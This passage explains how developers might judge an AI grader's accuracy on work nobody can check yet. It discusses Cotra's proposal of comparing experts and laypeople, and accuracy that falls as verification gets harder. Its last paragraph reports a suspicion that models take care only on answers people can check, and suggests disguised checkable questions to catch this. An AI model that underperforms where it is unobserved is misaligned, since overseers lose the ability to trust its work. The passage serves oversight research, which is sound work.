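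### From checkable to uncheckable work

Measuring a grader's accuracy directly requires questions whose answers someone can eventually establish. Nobody can yet establish whether the blood test will still be useful in twenty years, so a developer who relies on a grader for that question has to assume that it is as accurate there as on the questions used to test it.

If the same tools let people at several levels of ability supervise models well across several subjects, Cotra sees no particular reason for the tools to fail as soon as a model becomes slightly better than the best expert. For models beyond that point, she suggests giving the tools to both experts and ordinary people and comparing the models they train. Similar results would suggest that good supervision comes from the tools rather than personal expertise. But this is another test of agreement, so it could miss errors that both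 groups share.

One reviewer of Cotra's post was more pessimistic. He argued that success with medical advice may not carry over to questions about which outcomes are good for the world, because people largely agree on what makes medical advice good but not on what makes an outcome good.

Uncheckable work also tends to have more steps, less evidence and more room for a persuasive style than checkable work, all of which can affect grading. Developers can measure part of this effect by grouping questions with known answers according to how long experts needed to verify them, then comparing the grader's accuracy across the groups. Suppose a grader is right 90% of the time when verification takes an hour, 80% when it takes a day and 65% when it takes a month. Its average accuracy would then be a poor guide to its accuracy on questions that nobody can verify. If its accuracy stayed at 90% throughout,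 developers would have more reason to trust it on harder questions.

Even that result holds only if the model tries equally hard on both kinds of work. A model that can tell which answers people can check may be careful with those and careless with the rest, and Redwood Research suspects that current systems do this. Developers could test for it with questions that look uncheckable but aren't. For example, if a hospital has followed its patients for five years but hasn't yet published what happened to them, developers could ask the model how useful the blood test's results will be in five years' time.
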